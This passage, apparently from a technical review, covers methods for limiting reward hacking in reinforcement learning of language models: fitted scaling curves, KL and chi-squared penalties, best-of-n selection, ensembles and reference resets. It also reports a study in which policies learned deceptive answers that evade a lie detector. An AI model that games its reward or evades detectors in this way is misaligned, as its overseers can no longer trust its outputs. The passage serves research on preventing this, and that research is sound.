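These models saw easy problems throughout training, so correct answers may have stayed common enough to compete with hacks. In an easy-first curriculum, that competition weakens when training moves to the hard problems. This difference could reconcile the result with the finding that easy-first training speeds up hacking.

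### Separating the ceiling from the efficiency

The largest study to separate these two effects concerns ordinary performance. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing ways of training language models by reinforcement learning. They fitted each run with the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

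where R(C) is the pass rate after compute C and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The hack-rate formula is the special case with R₀ = 0 and B = 1.

Most of the runs trained an eight-billion-parameter model on math problems, with no KL penalty. Every 100 steps, the model answered 1,000 held-out problems 16 times each, and an automatic checker marked the answers. For the main comparisons, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours and checked its prediction against the next 8,000. In their longest run, a fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. Three repeats of the same recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so the researchers treated smaller differences as noise.

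The predicted ceiling depended heavily on the choice of curve. A power law fitted to the first half of the longest run predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem. The sigmoid predicted 0.645, and the real curve levelled off near 0.65. Estimating the ceiling of a hack rate from early data carries the same risk of choosing the wrong curve.

Numerical precision had one of the largest effects on the ceiling. Some GPUs generate responses while others update the model. The two groups run different code, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The update uses the ratio of these probabilities, and rounding errors distort that ratio. Computing the model's final layer in 32-bit floating point reduced the mismatch and raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

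The loss function, the batch size and the maximum response length also changed the ceiling, as did the clipping threshold in DAPO, a GRPO-like algorithm. As the upper threshold increased, which lets an update push probabilities further, the ceiling rose and then fell. Limiting the size of each update therefore affected where training ended up as well as its speed.

Other choices, including how the program averages the loss, how it normalizes rewards, and whether it penalizes length, mainly changed efficiency. The length penalty applied only to correct answers. It started at 12,000 tokens and grew steadily until it cancelled the full reward of 1 at 14,000. Khatri and colleagues used it in place of their usual method, which interrupts the model's reasoning and makes it answer. After 16,000 GPU-hours, the penalty had brought no improvement, and the ceilings agreed within the margin of error.

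The study also includes a real case in which stopping early would have led an experimenter to reject the better setting. Allowing responses of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, but it also raised C_mid from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours. According to the fitted curves, when the shorter-response run had made half of its eventual gain, the longer-response run had made only about 6% of its own.

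A choice that moves the ceiling in one recipe may not move it in another. Khatri and colleagues combined the best options into a final recipe, and their eight-billion-parameter model lost very little when they removed the precision fix from it. The fix helped again on a larger model, Llama-4 Scout. A regularizer's effect on the ceiling could also depend on the recipe and the model.

The precision result also shows that a fitted ceiling is different from an optimum. The fix added no term to the reward, so the best policy under the objective stayed the same, but training came closer to it. A safety term that lowers the ceiling on hacking may likewise do so by changing the path of training rather than the optimum. Calculating the optimum, where possible, can show which of the two it changed.

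Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rate, not hacking. If a policy had learned to fool the checker, its pass rate would have risen, and so would the fitted ceiling. Their curve can't describe a rise followed by a fall, because it only moves towards A. Some of their less stable runs did get worse with more compute, in one case after about 3,500 GPU-hours. Overoptimization produces the same rise and fall in true reward, and a sigmoid fitted before the peak would predict a plateau instead of the decline.

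One method is to fit the acceptance rate and the hack rate separately, then subtract the second from the first. Suppose the share of accepted answers is 1/(1 + 1/C) and the hack rate is 0.9/(1 + 10/C). Both rise as C grows, but the difference between them, which is the share of correct answers, rises to 54% at C = 3.5, drops to 17% by C = 100 and approaches 10% after that. This method requires labels for the hacks, and it works only once the measured hack rate is above zero, because until then there is no hacking curve to fit.

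### The effect of β depends on the proxy

Few published studies cover every combination of coefficient and training length. More often, researchers vary the coefficient at a single training length. This can reveal a threshold coefficient, but it can't show whether the threshold would move with more training.

Cundy and Gleave did this in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) for a model trained using a lie detector. Their dataset has about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicts the background. They trained a detector on 5% of the examples to recognize deceptive answers from the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then simulated annotators who prefer deceptive answers unless the detector flags them, assigning a value of 2 to an undetected lie, 1 to a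 truthful answer and −1 to a detected lie. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these annotators choose an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time but seldom choose a detected one.

A reward model was trained on these choices, and a policy was trained against it using GRPO with a KL penalty. The reference policy rarely lied, even though it had been fine-tuned on the preferred answers. GPT-4o judged whether the final policy's answers were deceptive, and its judgments matched human labels 91% of the time.

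Cundy and Gleave varied β at two detector thresholds. The stricter threshold caught about 68% of lies and wrongly flagged 0.1% of truthful answers, while the looser one caught about 91% and wrongly flagged 1%. At the stricter threshold, about 90% of the policy's answers were deceptive and escaped the detector when β was below 0.05, and the rate of deception fell towards zero as β rose. At the looser threshold, β made much less difference, and the policy stayed mostly honest.

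The coefficient needed to prevent hacking therefore depends on the detector as well as the penalty, and a value that is safe with one detector may be far too small with another. The training algorithm also matters. With direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs instead of the policy's own samples, and a detector of about 90% accuracy, the rate of deception stayed below 10% at every β tested.

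These results don't establish that the honest policies were optimal. Cundy and Gleave point out that the labelling scheme still rewards undetected lies most, whichever detector they use. They suggest that with the 91% detector, the training data contained too few undetected lies for the reward model to learn that these were worth more. More data or a more capable reward model might remove that protection. In a related experiment, they trained a reward model directly on the underlying rewards, and policies then needed a more accurate detector to stay honest.

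The length of training was also fixed, at 150,000 sampled responses, or about 290 batches. The experiments used at least two seeds and a learning rate that declined over the run. A policy that was honest at the end may have reached a stable optimum, or training may have ended before it became dishonest. Repeating the sweep at two and four times the length would help determine which happened.

### When a strong penalty also stops learning

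A coefficient high enough to prevent hacking may also prevent improvement. Useful coefficients lie between those that allow hacking and those that keep the policy nearly identical to the reference policy. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) measured this range for several penalties in five environments, with five seeds for each coefficient.

One environment simulates traffic where an on-ramp joins a highway. The proxy reward is the average speed of all cars, and the true reward is based on short commuting times. Without a penalty, the trained cars stop on the ramp, and the cars behind them wait forever while highway traffic speeds past and raises the average. Another environment simulates a diabetic patient, and its proxy reward gives too much weight to the cost of insulin.

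Laidlaw and colleagues compared two ways of measuring the distance from the reference policy. Action-distribution penalties compare what the two policies do in the same situation, while occupancy penalties compare how often they end up in each situation, or in each combination of situation and action. The difference matters when small changes add up. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step is close to the reference in its actions, but the patient's glucose may drift far outside the healthy range. An occupancy penalty penalizes that drift directly. A second neural network, trained to tell the two policies' situations apart, estimates the occupancy distance.

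They recommend the chi-squared version of this penalty, which charges more steeply than KL for situations that the reference policy rarely reaches. Their argument starts from r, the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy. With gains measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancies. If r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, for example, any proxy gain above 0.6 standard deviations guarantees that the true reward has also improved. The higher the correlation, the weaker the penalty can be. The guarantee depends on knowing r, so someone still has to measure true reward under the reference policy.

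In the traffic environment, the window has a sharp lower edge. With the chi-squared penalty on situations and actions together, the median true reward was about −54,000 at a coefficient of 0.00001, rose to −1,350 at 0.00002, and reached its best value of −1,150 at 0.00004. Stronger penalties moved it back towards the reference policy's −2,280, and at 0.0002 it was −1,850. At 0.00002, the standard deviation across the five seeds was about 30,000 despite the good median, so some runs must still have hacked badly. An experimenter who ran only one seed there could have concluded either that the penalty worked or that it failed.

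In the glucose environment, no coefficient made the action-distribution penalties improve on the reference policy, which scored −72,600. Their best score was −73,400, while the policy trained without a penalty scored −599,000. Penalizing occupancy instead raised the best score to −47,600, close to the −43,400 of a policy trained on the true reward.

For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two kinds of penalty are the same, so the only choice is between chi-squared and KL. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against a 70-million-parameter reward model and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. The median gold score was 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 after training without a penalty.

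| Coefficient | Chi-squared penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00008 | 9.20 | 8.80 |
| 0.00025 | 14.05 | 9.48 |
| 0.0008 | 16.94 | 8.84 |
| 0.0025 | 16.84 | 14.22 |
| 0.008 | 16.71 | 12.73 |
| 0.025 | 16.59 | 16.81 |
| 0.08 | 16.43 | 16.52 |
| 0.25 | 16.22 | 16.33 |
| 0.8 | 16.13 | 16.25 |

The same coefficient means different things for the two penalties, so the rows aren't directly comparable, but the widths of the coefficient ranges that beat the reference policy are. That range was hundredfold for the chi-squared penalty and about threefold for the KL penalty. Their best scores differ by only 0.13, so the main advantage of the chi-squared penalty here is that developers are less likely to choose a bad coefficient. Even at the best KL coefficient, one of the five seeds hacked, and its answers won only 12% of comparisons with the reference policy's answers. The chi-squared seeds all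 won between 52% and 54%.

Every run in a given environment had the same length, so these tables also cover only one training length per environment. A policy trained with a coefficient just above the lower edge might have started hacking if training had continued. The upper edge is less likely to move, because a strong penalty keeps the policy near the reference however long training runs.

### When no coefficient works

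Sometimes no value of the coefficient λ works. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) worked out when this happens by comparing three policies. The reference policy is safe but mediocre, the hacking policy has learned from the proxy reward, and the best policy has learned from the true reward. If J is a policy's proxy reward and D is its distance from the reference policy, the penalized objective is J − λD. A useful λ has to make this objective higher for the best policy than for the other two.

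To beat the reference policy, whose distance is zero, the best policy needs

λ < (J_best − J_ref) / D_best.

To beat the hacking policy, if that policy lies farther from the reference, it needs

λ > (J_hack − J_best) / (D_hack − D_best).

Suppose the proxy rewards are 0 for the reference policy, 4 for the best policy and 10 for the hacking policy, and the best and hacking policies are at distances 2 and 6 from the reference. The best policy is then optimal only if λ is between 1.5 and 2. This range shrinks as the best policy's distance from the reference grows. At a distance of 3, λ would have to be both below 1.33 and above 2, which is impossible. If the hacking policy has more proxy reward than the best policy and is also closer to the reference, no λ makes the best policy optimal.

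Opryshko and colleagues checked these conditions in four small grid worlds, with ten seeds each and with both chi-squared and KL distances between occupancies. In one world, the agent is supposed to push a box upwards but can collect a false reward by pressing a cell at the bottom. Their agents estimate the value of each action, so they had to convert these estimates into policies to measure distances. When the probability of choosing an action rose smoothly with its estimated value, no seed had a workable λ in three of the worlds, but every seed had one in the fourth. When the policies almost always took the action with the highest estimate, the share of seeds with a workable λ ranged from 0% to 60%, depending on the world and the distance. A λ that works for one seed may also fail for another.

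They calculated this from policies they had already trained, and did not train any with the penalty. A penalized run could produce a fourth policy that improves on the reference without being the best, as happened in several of the environments that Laidlaw and colleagues studied. An empty window means only that the penalty can't favour the best policy.

One of the four worlds is a tomato-watering task, and Laidlaw and colleagues had good results with an occupancy penalty in their own version. Their penalized policy scored 9.17, compared with 5.86 for the reference policy and 8.54 for one trained on the true reward. The penalty probably worked well because their reference policy was close to a very good one. They had trained it on the true reward and then added random actions 10% of the time. The reference policy in the later study had learned in a version of the task without the exploit,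 and its behaviour carried over only imperfectly to the full version. In that study's calculation for this task, a workable λ existed for at most 30% of seeds.

Opryshko and colleagues propose a method without a distance penalty. When the agent has a new experience, the program trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without. It then scores both copies with the agent's current estimate of long-term reward, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In the four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, the resulting agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The agent must start with examples that contain no hacking, and in the robot tasks training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. The method also fails if the agent's estimate for the exploit is already high, because learning to hack then raises the score.

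## Comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning

A grid of coefficients and training lengths takes many training runs. When a policy hacks, the grid doesn't show whether the scoring rule or the training procedure caused it. Best-of-n helps separate the two because it applies the same score to responses from a fixed model, so learning rates, shared parameters and the order of the problems cannot affect the result.

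### Separating the score from the training

Best-of-n sampling leaves the model's weights unchanged. If true reward rises with n and then falls, the score is therefore at fault, because the highest-scoring responses must be worse on average than those scoring slightly lower. If true reward keeps rising with n but falls during reinforcement learning with the same score, there are two likely causes. Training may have changed the policy in ways the score did not favour, for example because updates on one prompt altered responses to others. Or training may have reached bad, high-scoring responses that the fixed model almost never produces.

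Independent, light-tailed errors in the score don't normally cause true reward to fall, for much the same reason as in the KL-penalized case. When true reward and error are both normally distributed, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* shows that the fraction of each proxy gain that is real equals the variance of the true reward divided by the variance of the proxy. If the true reward and the error have equal variance, half of each gain is real. A fall in true reward therefore suggests that the errors depend on the response's content or have heavy tails.

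With a verifier that only accepts or rejects, the mix of correct and hacked answers among the accepted ones is the same at every n in best-of-n and at every β in the KL-penalized optimum. In the digit-replacement task of Moya and colleagues, about 44% of accepted responses were correct before reinforcement learning. If that mix were the same on every prompt, best-of-n with a large n would be right about 44% of the time, whereas GRPO training made the hack dominant and ended at 2.2%.

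Best-of-n also uses only the ranking of the scores and ignores the gaps between them. This makes it a sharp test of a corrective term. In the three-response example, where the designers subtract λ from the exploit's score of 2, the average true reward of the selected response is:

| n | λ = 0 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| 17 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
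| 100 | −0.27 | −0.27 | 1.00 |

At λ = 0.9, the exploit still scores 1.1 and the good response scores 1, so the correction has no effect at any n, although it looked successful in a short run of reinforcement learning. At λ = 1.1, the good response ranks first and the curve no longer turns down. Real prompts differ in how much the exploit outscores the good response, so a weak correction would fix some of them and the curve would change more gradually as λ increases.

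The uncorrected peak of 0.55 is also far above 0.167, the true reward of the best KL-penalized policy in this example. The exponential formula gives the exploit more weight the larger its lead in proxy reward, whereas best-of-n ignores the size of the lead.

### Terms that best-of-n can test

Best-of-n can test any term that changes the score of a finished response, such as a length penalty or a deduction for responses that a detector flags. The experimenter draws one large batch of responses to each prompt and rescores it at every λ, without training a new policy. The same batch covers every smaller n. If the experimenter sorts N responses from the lowest score to the highest, the response in position i is the best of a random subset of size n with probability

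C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the true rewards with these weights gives the whole curve. Because the curves for different λ come from the same responses, luck in sampling affects them similarly, and small differences are easier to detect.

Clipping, gradient regularization and reference resets act on updates, so they have no counterpart in best-of-n. Potential-based shaping has no effect because it never changes the ranking of responses. The KL penalty also has no effect, because every response comes from the reference policy and so has a log-ratio of zero.

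Sampling can still approximate the policy that a KL penalty favours. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes best-of-Poisson, which draws one response plus a Poisson-distributed number of extra ones and keeps the highest-scoring. For uniformly distributed scores, its KL distance is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible at the same average proxy reward. An experimenter can therefore approximate the KL-penalized optimum without training a policy for each β. However, the match requires converting scores to percentiles, because reinforcement learning on raw scores has a different optimum that gives more weight to very large scores.

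### The KL distance of best-of-n

The KL distance of best-of-n has a simple formula. Rank the reference policy's responses to a prompt by proxy reward, and let u be a response's percentile as a number from 0 to 1. If no two responses tie, u is uniformly distributed. The best of n responses falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n · uⁿ⁻¹. This is also the factor by which best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at percentile u. The KL distance is the average logarithm of that factor:

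KL = log n + (n − 1) · (average of log u).

For the best of n responses, the average of log u is −1/n, which gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The distance is about 1.4 nats at n = 10, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10 at n = 60,000. Beyond small n, each doubling of n adds about 0.69 nats. Because the distance depends only on n, a plot comparing two scoring rules can use n as its horizontal axis.

Ties make the true distance smaller than the formula gives. If a verifier accepts half of the responses to a prompt, selection can at most return an accepted response every time, which is a distance of log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. With an accept-or-reject score, the experimenter should instead use the acceptance rate on each prompt to calculate the distance.

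### Exploits too rare to sample

The factor n · uⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n, so best-of-n can make a rare response at most n times as common. An exploit with reference probability p appears among n samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, the chances are:

| n | KL distance (nats) | Chance that the exploit appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.1% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 5.8% |
| 693,000 | 12.4 | 50% |

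Reinforcement learning has no such limit. A run that samples 512 responses per step draws 512,000 in 1,000 steps. Even if the probability of this exploit stays at one in a million per response, the run has about a 40% chance of sampling it at least once. An update can then make the exploit more common in all later steps.

Reinforcement learning can also reach an exploit gradually. Suppose the exploit combines two independent habits, each of which appears in one response in a thousand and raises the proxy reward by itself. Training can make each habit common separately, and then the combination is no longer rare. Best-of-n always samples from the original model, where the combination appears in one response in a million.

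A best-of-n curve that never falls is weak evidence that the score is safe to train on. Best-of-n can also hide the benefit of a penalty that helps in reinforcement learning. In Coste and colleagues' ensemble experiment, penalizing disagreement between the five reward models made almost no difference to the win rate in best-of-n but clearly raised it in reinforcement learning. This is probably because training moved the policy to unfamiliar responses, on which the reward models disagreed more.

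### Choosing an axis for the comparison

When Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimized the same proxies by both methods, the gold score rose and then fell at far greater KL distances with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. Best-of-n stays close to the reference policy, and its distance grows only with log n. Each reinforcement learning step starts from the policy the previous step produced, and without a KL penalty the distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL distance should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods.

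The two methods looked much more alike on a plot of gold score against proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first had a lower gold score than best-of-n at the same proxy score, but it later peaked at a higher gold score. Proxy score is therefore the better axis for comparing the two methods under one scoring rule. It works poorly for comparing a score with and without a corrective term, because the term changes the units. For that comparison, the experimenter can use n in best-of-n and KL distance in reinforcement learning.

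Reinforcement learning's higher peak also means that the best result from best-of-n isn't an upper limit on what optimizing against a proxy can achieve. A regularized policy may beat best-of-n because of reinforcement learning rather than the regularizer, so the proper baseline is still the unregularized reinforcement learning run.

### Four possible curves

Let v(u) be the average true reward of responses at proxy percentile u. Best-of-n then has an average true reward of ∫ v(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du, and increasing n moves the weight towards the top percentiles. Khalaf and colleagues describe four shapes, which depend on whether true reward rises or falls with the proxy at each end of the ranking:

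| Among the lowest scores, true reward | Among the highest scores, true reward | Effect of increasing n |
|---|---|---|
| rises | rises | steady improvement |
| rises | falls | improvement, then decline |
| falls | rises | decline, then improvement |
| falls | falls | immediate decline |

They call the second shape reward hacking, and its turning point the hacking threshold. At the threshold,

∫ v(u) · (1 + n log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

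The bracket is positive for percentiles above exp(−1/n) and negative below. At n = 100 the boundary is the 99th percentile, so increasing n helps only if the top 1% of responses are better, in a weighted average, than the rest.

No other shape can occur if v(u) changes direction at most once. Khalaf and colleagues claim the same for any bounded true reward, but that is too strong. Suppose responses have a true reward of 1 between the 60th and 90th percentiles and again between the 99th and 99.99th, and 0 elsewhere. The average true reward is 0.57 at n = 4, 0.29 at n = 25, 0.94 at n = 500 and 0.37 at n = 10,000. An experimenter who stopped at n = 25 would see a peak and a decline but miss a much higher peak at larger n.

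As n grows without limit, the average true reward of best-of-n approaches that of the highest-scoring responses, so a corrective term changes this limit only if it changes which responses score highest. A test with finite n samples few of these responses. If the score is wrong only for the top one in 100,000 responses, best-of-512 selects one of them 0.5% of the time, best-of-8,192 about 8% and best-of-60,000 about 45%. A curve that is still rising at the largest n tested is therefore consistent with both steady improvement and hacking that begins at a larger n.

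In their main experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. They trained 44-million-parameter proxy reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with 25% of the labels flipped, and used a larger reward model as the gold model. In several cases, the gold score rose and then fell as n increased. To prevent this decline, they used soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n responses at random but favours high scores to a degree set by a temperature. With a well-chosen temperature, it reached the same peak as ordinary best-of-n and avoided the later decline.

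Tuning the temperature is a form of early stopping. It reduces the optimization pressure on the score without changing how the score ranks responses, and choosing the temperature required true-reward scores.

### Ensembles and shared errors

Pessimistic scoring subtracts from each response's score an estimate of how unreliable that score is. Ensembles were an early version, and the cautious ones that Coste and colleagues tested showed no fall in gold score up to n = 12,500. Later in 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) cite this result in *From Curiosity to Caution* as a reason to look for another method.

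Ensembles fall short because their members share errors. A variance penalty lowers the reward only when they disagree. If all five reward models overrate padded answers by 2 points, their average is 2 points too high and their variance is unaffected, so no value of λ removes the error. Models trained on the same comparisons are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

The flat curves up to n = 12,500 are therefore good evidence that the ensembles removed errors on which their members differed, but they don't establish that the top-ranked response is now good. A decline could still occur at larger n if all the members overrate an exploit that the reference policy produces less than once in 12,500 responses.

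### Coverage and a pessimistic way of selecting

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study how much true reward best-of-n can lose by selecting responses with an imperfect proxy. Three of these researchers had earlier recommended the chi-squared penalty for training. They measure the proxy's quality by ε, its root-mean-square error on responses from the reference policy. A response that exploits the proxy hardly affects ε if the reference policy rarely produces it, but best-of-n can make that response up to n times as likely. The average error on selected responses can therefore grow to about ε√(n/2).

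The other quantity in their analysis is coverage. Take a good policy as the standard of comparison. For each of its responses, divide the probability under that policy by the probability under the reference, and call the average ratio C. A small C means that the reference policy already writes good responses fairly often. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall of best-of-n from the good policy is at most

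C/n + ε√n.

As n increases, the first part shrinks because the sample is more likely to contain a good response, while the second grows because the sample is also more likely to contain a badly overrated one. With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, the bound is lowest at n ≈ 217, where it is 0.22. At n = 10,000 it reaches 1 and no longer guarantees anything. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the shortfall grows in proportion to ε√n, apart from logarithmic factors, so the decline at large n isn't an artefact of a loose bound.

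One alternative to best-of-n samples from the policy that maximizes the same proxy reward minus a chi-squared penalty. It draws n responses and uses them to estimate each one's weight, the factor by which the optimal policy multiplies its probability under the reference policy. It then accepts each response in turn with probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted. The penalty's coefficient λ determines the optimal policy, and therefore the strength of selection, while a larger n only brings the result closer to that policy. With rewards up to 1 and λ = 0.05, this takes about 20 samples times a logarithmic factor. Sampling from the KL-penalized optimum in the same way at β = 0.05 could take about exp(20), or 485 million.

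Huang and colleagues tested both methods with up to 8,192 responses per prompt, or about 8 nats, mainly on questions with a single correct answer. On GSM8K, with Phi-3-Mini as the reference policy and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference policy, while the alternative raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n gained 13.1% and the alternative 12.4%. Huang and colleagues chose the best λ for the alternative but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n, which favours the alternative. Yu and colleagues observe that the alternative struggles to beat best-of-n when n is also set to its best value.

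Here, unlike with an ensemble, the curve levels off because λ limits how strongly the method can act on the score's ranking, which still places the exploit where it did before. The result resembles a KL-penalized run that has converged. Increasing n further would reveal little because the policy has stopped changing, but lowering λ could bring the exploit back. The guarantee is only a lower bound on true reward, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that true reward may start above it and then decline towards it.

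### The caution method

Yu and colleagues also correct the score, but with a single reward model. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary responses from the reference policy. The network's prediction error tends to be large on unusual responses, and their method, called caution, subtracts this error from the reward. This reverses a technique from exploration research that gives an agent extra reward for situations that such a network predicts badly.

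They sampled up to 512 responses per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and trained the predictor only on GSM8K problems. In the table, λ sets the mix of the two standardized scores, from the reward model alone at 0 to the prediction error alone at 1:

| λ | Best GSM8K accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 79.5% | 72.5% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| 0.6 | 81.5% | 80.2% |
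| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| 1 | 81.3% | 79.8% |

Without the regularizer, stopping at the best n gave 78.9% accuracy, which is the early-stopping baseline. With the regularizer at λ = 0.8, accuracy peaked higher, at 82.1%, so the regularizer did more than limit selection. At λ = 0.2, accuracy still fell by 7 points after its peak, much as it did with the uncorrected score.

Yu and colleagues write that accuracy with caution rose with n throughout the range. This doesn't quite match their main GSM8K results, in which accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was 81.1% at n = 512. With one variant of the predictor, the peak and the final value were both 82.2%. The evidence supports a higher peak followed by a plateau or a slight decline. It extends only to 5.2 nats, well short of the 8 to 10 nats in the other experiments, so a rarer exploit could still appear beyond that range.

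On harder problems, selection still exploited the reward model despite the penalty. With the reward model alone, accuracy on BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7% at n = 512. Adding the penalty slowed the fall, from 18.5% to 11.0%. Selecting by the prediction error alone gave 22.1% at n = 512, so including the reward model lowered accuracy on these tasks.

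The penalty seems to detect unusual form more than wrong reasoning. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution to a word problem first out of 1,000 responses. The solution lacked the required answer format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. Yu and colleagues note that the penalty also filters out many responses to easy problems that have the right answer in the wrong format, so some of the gain may come from formatting. A familiar-looking wrong answer would receive little penalty. A more accurate predictor also did worse, because it predicted the activations well even on unusual responses.

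Their theory supports the method under strong assumptions. It assumes that true reward depends on a few features of a response, that the proxy also gives weight to irrelevant features, and that all the features are normally distributed. If λ exceeds a threshold set by the proxy's weight on the irrelevant features, the method's shortfall from the best available response stays bounded as n grows. But in this model, true reward never declines under ordinary best-of-n. If the irrelevant features contribute as much variance to the proxy as the true reward does, ordinary best-of-n achieves about 71% of the best possible reward at every n above 1. The theorem therefore proves that caution improves selection with a noisy proxy, but the model doesn't include the rise and fall in true reward that caution was designed to prevent.

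Yu and colleagues did not train a policy on the penalized score. Reinforcement learning could find responses that the reward model overrates and the predictor treats as familiar, including many that would almost never appear among 512 samples from a fixed model.

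## Terms that change the path but not the calculated optimum

Best-of-n can test a regularizer that changes the scores of finished responses, but some regularizers act only on the updates. With such a term, the calculated optimum is the same as without it, or the same as under a weaker KL penalty, so the calculation predicts no benefit. The term can still change which policy training reaches.

Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment shows how much the path can matter when the objective stays fixed. In it, the KL-penalized optimum keeps the starting model's hacked share on every prompt, for any β. They trained without a penalty and with exact gradients, so there was no sampling noise. When one planted wrong answer passed on all 64 prompts, the average hacked share started at about 13%. At a learning rate of 0.001, ten seeds ended with shares between 2% and 56%. At 0.003, the share rose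 in all ten seeds, by an average of 60 percentage points. But when each prompt had its own copy of the network, so that updates on one prompt could not affect the others, the share fell by 9 points.

If a larger learning rate can turn a mostly honest run into a hacking one, a regularizer that alters the updates might do the reverse. Ackermann and colleagues studied two candidates, reference resets and gradient regularization.

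### Reference resets

A run with reference resets begins like any KL-penalized run, with the original model as the reference policy and a fixed β. After a set number of steps, a copy of the current policy becomes the new reference. This returns the KL distance in the penalty to zero, and training continues with the same β until the next reset.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) reset the reference model to keep long runs on reasoning tasks from stalling. As training progressed, the KL term came to dominate the loss and the updates shrank. Moving the reference closer to the current model let training continue to improve it. The runs also restarted the optimizer at each reset.

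To find the calculated optimum, suppose that every round of training continues until it reaches the best policy under its own objective. Write π₀ for the original model and ∝ for "proportional to". By the formula for the KL-penalized optimum, the first round ends at

π₁(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

The second round has π₁ as its reference, so it ends at

π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(2r(y)/β).

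Each further round adds another r(y)/β to the exponent. After k rounds,

π_k(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(k · r(y)/β) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/(β/k)),

which is the optimum of a single round with the coefficient β/k. Five rounds at β = 0.3 should therefore end where one round at β = 0.06 does.

In these calculations, resets gradually weaken the penalty. In the three-response example with β = 1, the average true reward is 0.160 after one round, 0.089 after two, −0.292 after three and −0.673 after four. In the idealized model where a KL penalty changes only the timing of training, resets also move the policy along the same path. If a run with resets beats every fixed β, the cause must be something these calculations leave out.

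### Resets compared with every fixed coefficient

Ackermann and colleagues tested this on TL;DR, a task of summarizing Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled about 278,000 pairs of summaries for training the reward model, and later judged the results. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the trained policy's summary to the reference summary in the dataset:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
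|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped three of the four models by 8 to 16 points. The fourth, Qwen 1.5B, already did best with a fixed reference, and resets changed its score by only half a point. The paper doesn't report the spread across seeds, so that half-point difference means little.

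The larger gains don't seem to come from a badly chosen β. For Pythia 1B, the experimenters tried six fixed values between 0.03 and 0.08. At equal KL distance from the original model, the run with resets had a higher gold score than the runs at any of these values. By the test of overlaid curves, resets produced an improvement that neither a weaker penalty nor early stopping could.

The experimenters also compared Pythia 1B with resets at β = 0.3 and without resets at β = 0.06. At step 1,200, the proxy rewards were roughly similar, as the calculation predicts, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. Six rounds of 200 steps correspond to β = 0.05 rather than 0.06, but that difference is too small to explain much of the gap in gold reward.

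Ackermann and colleagues tested whether resets help only because the penalty is strong early in training and weak later. They kept the original reference and lowered the coefficient to β/i in round i, which gives each round the same calculated optimum as resets. This schedule beat a fixed β but did not match resets. They suggest that resets hold the policy near the good region it found in the previous round, while the schedule always pulls it back towards the original model.

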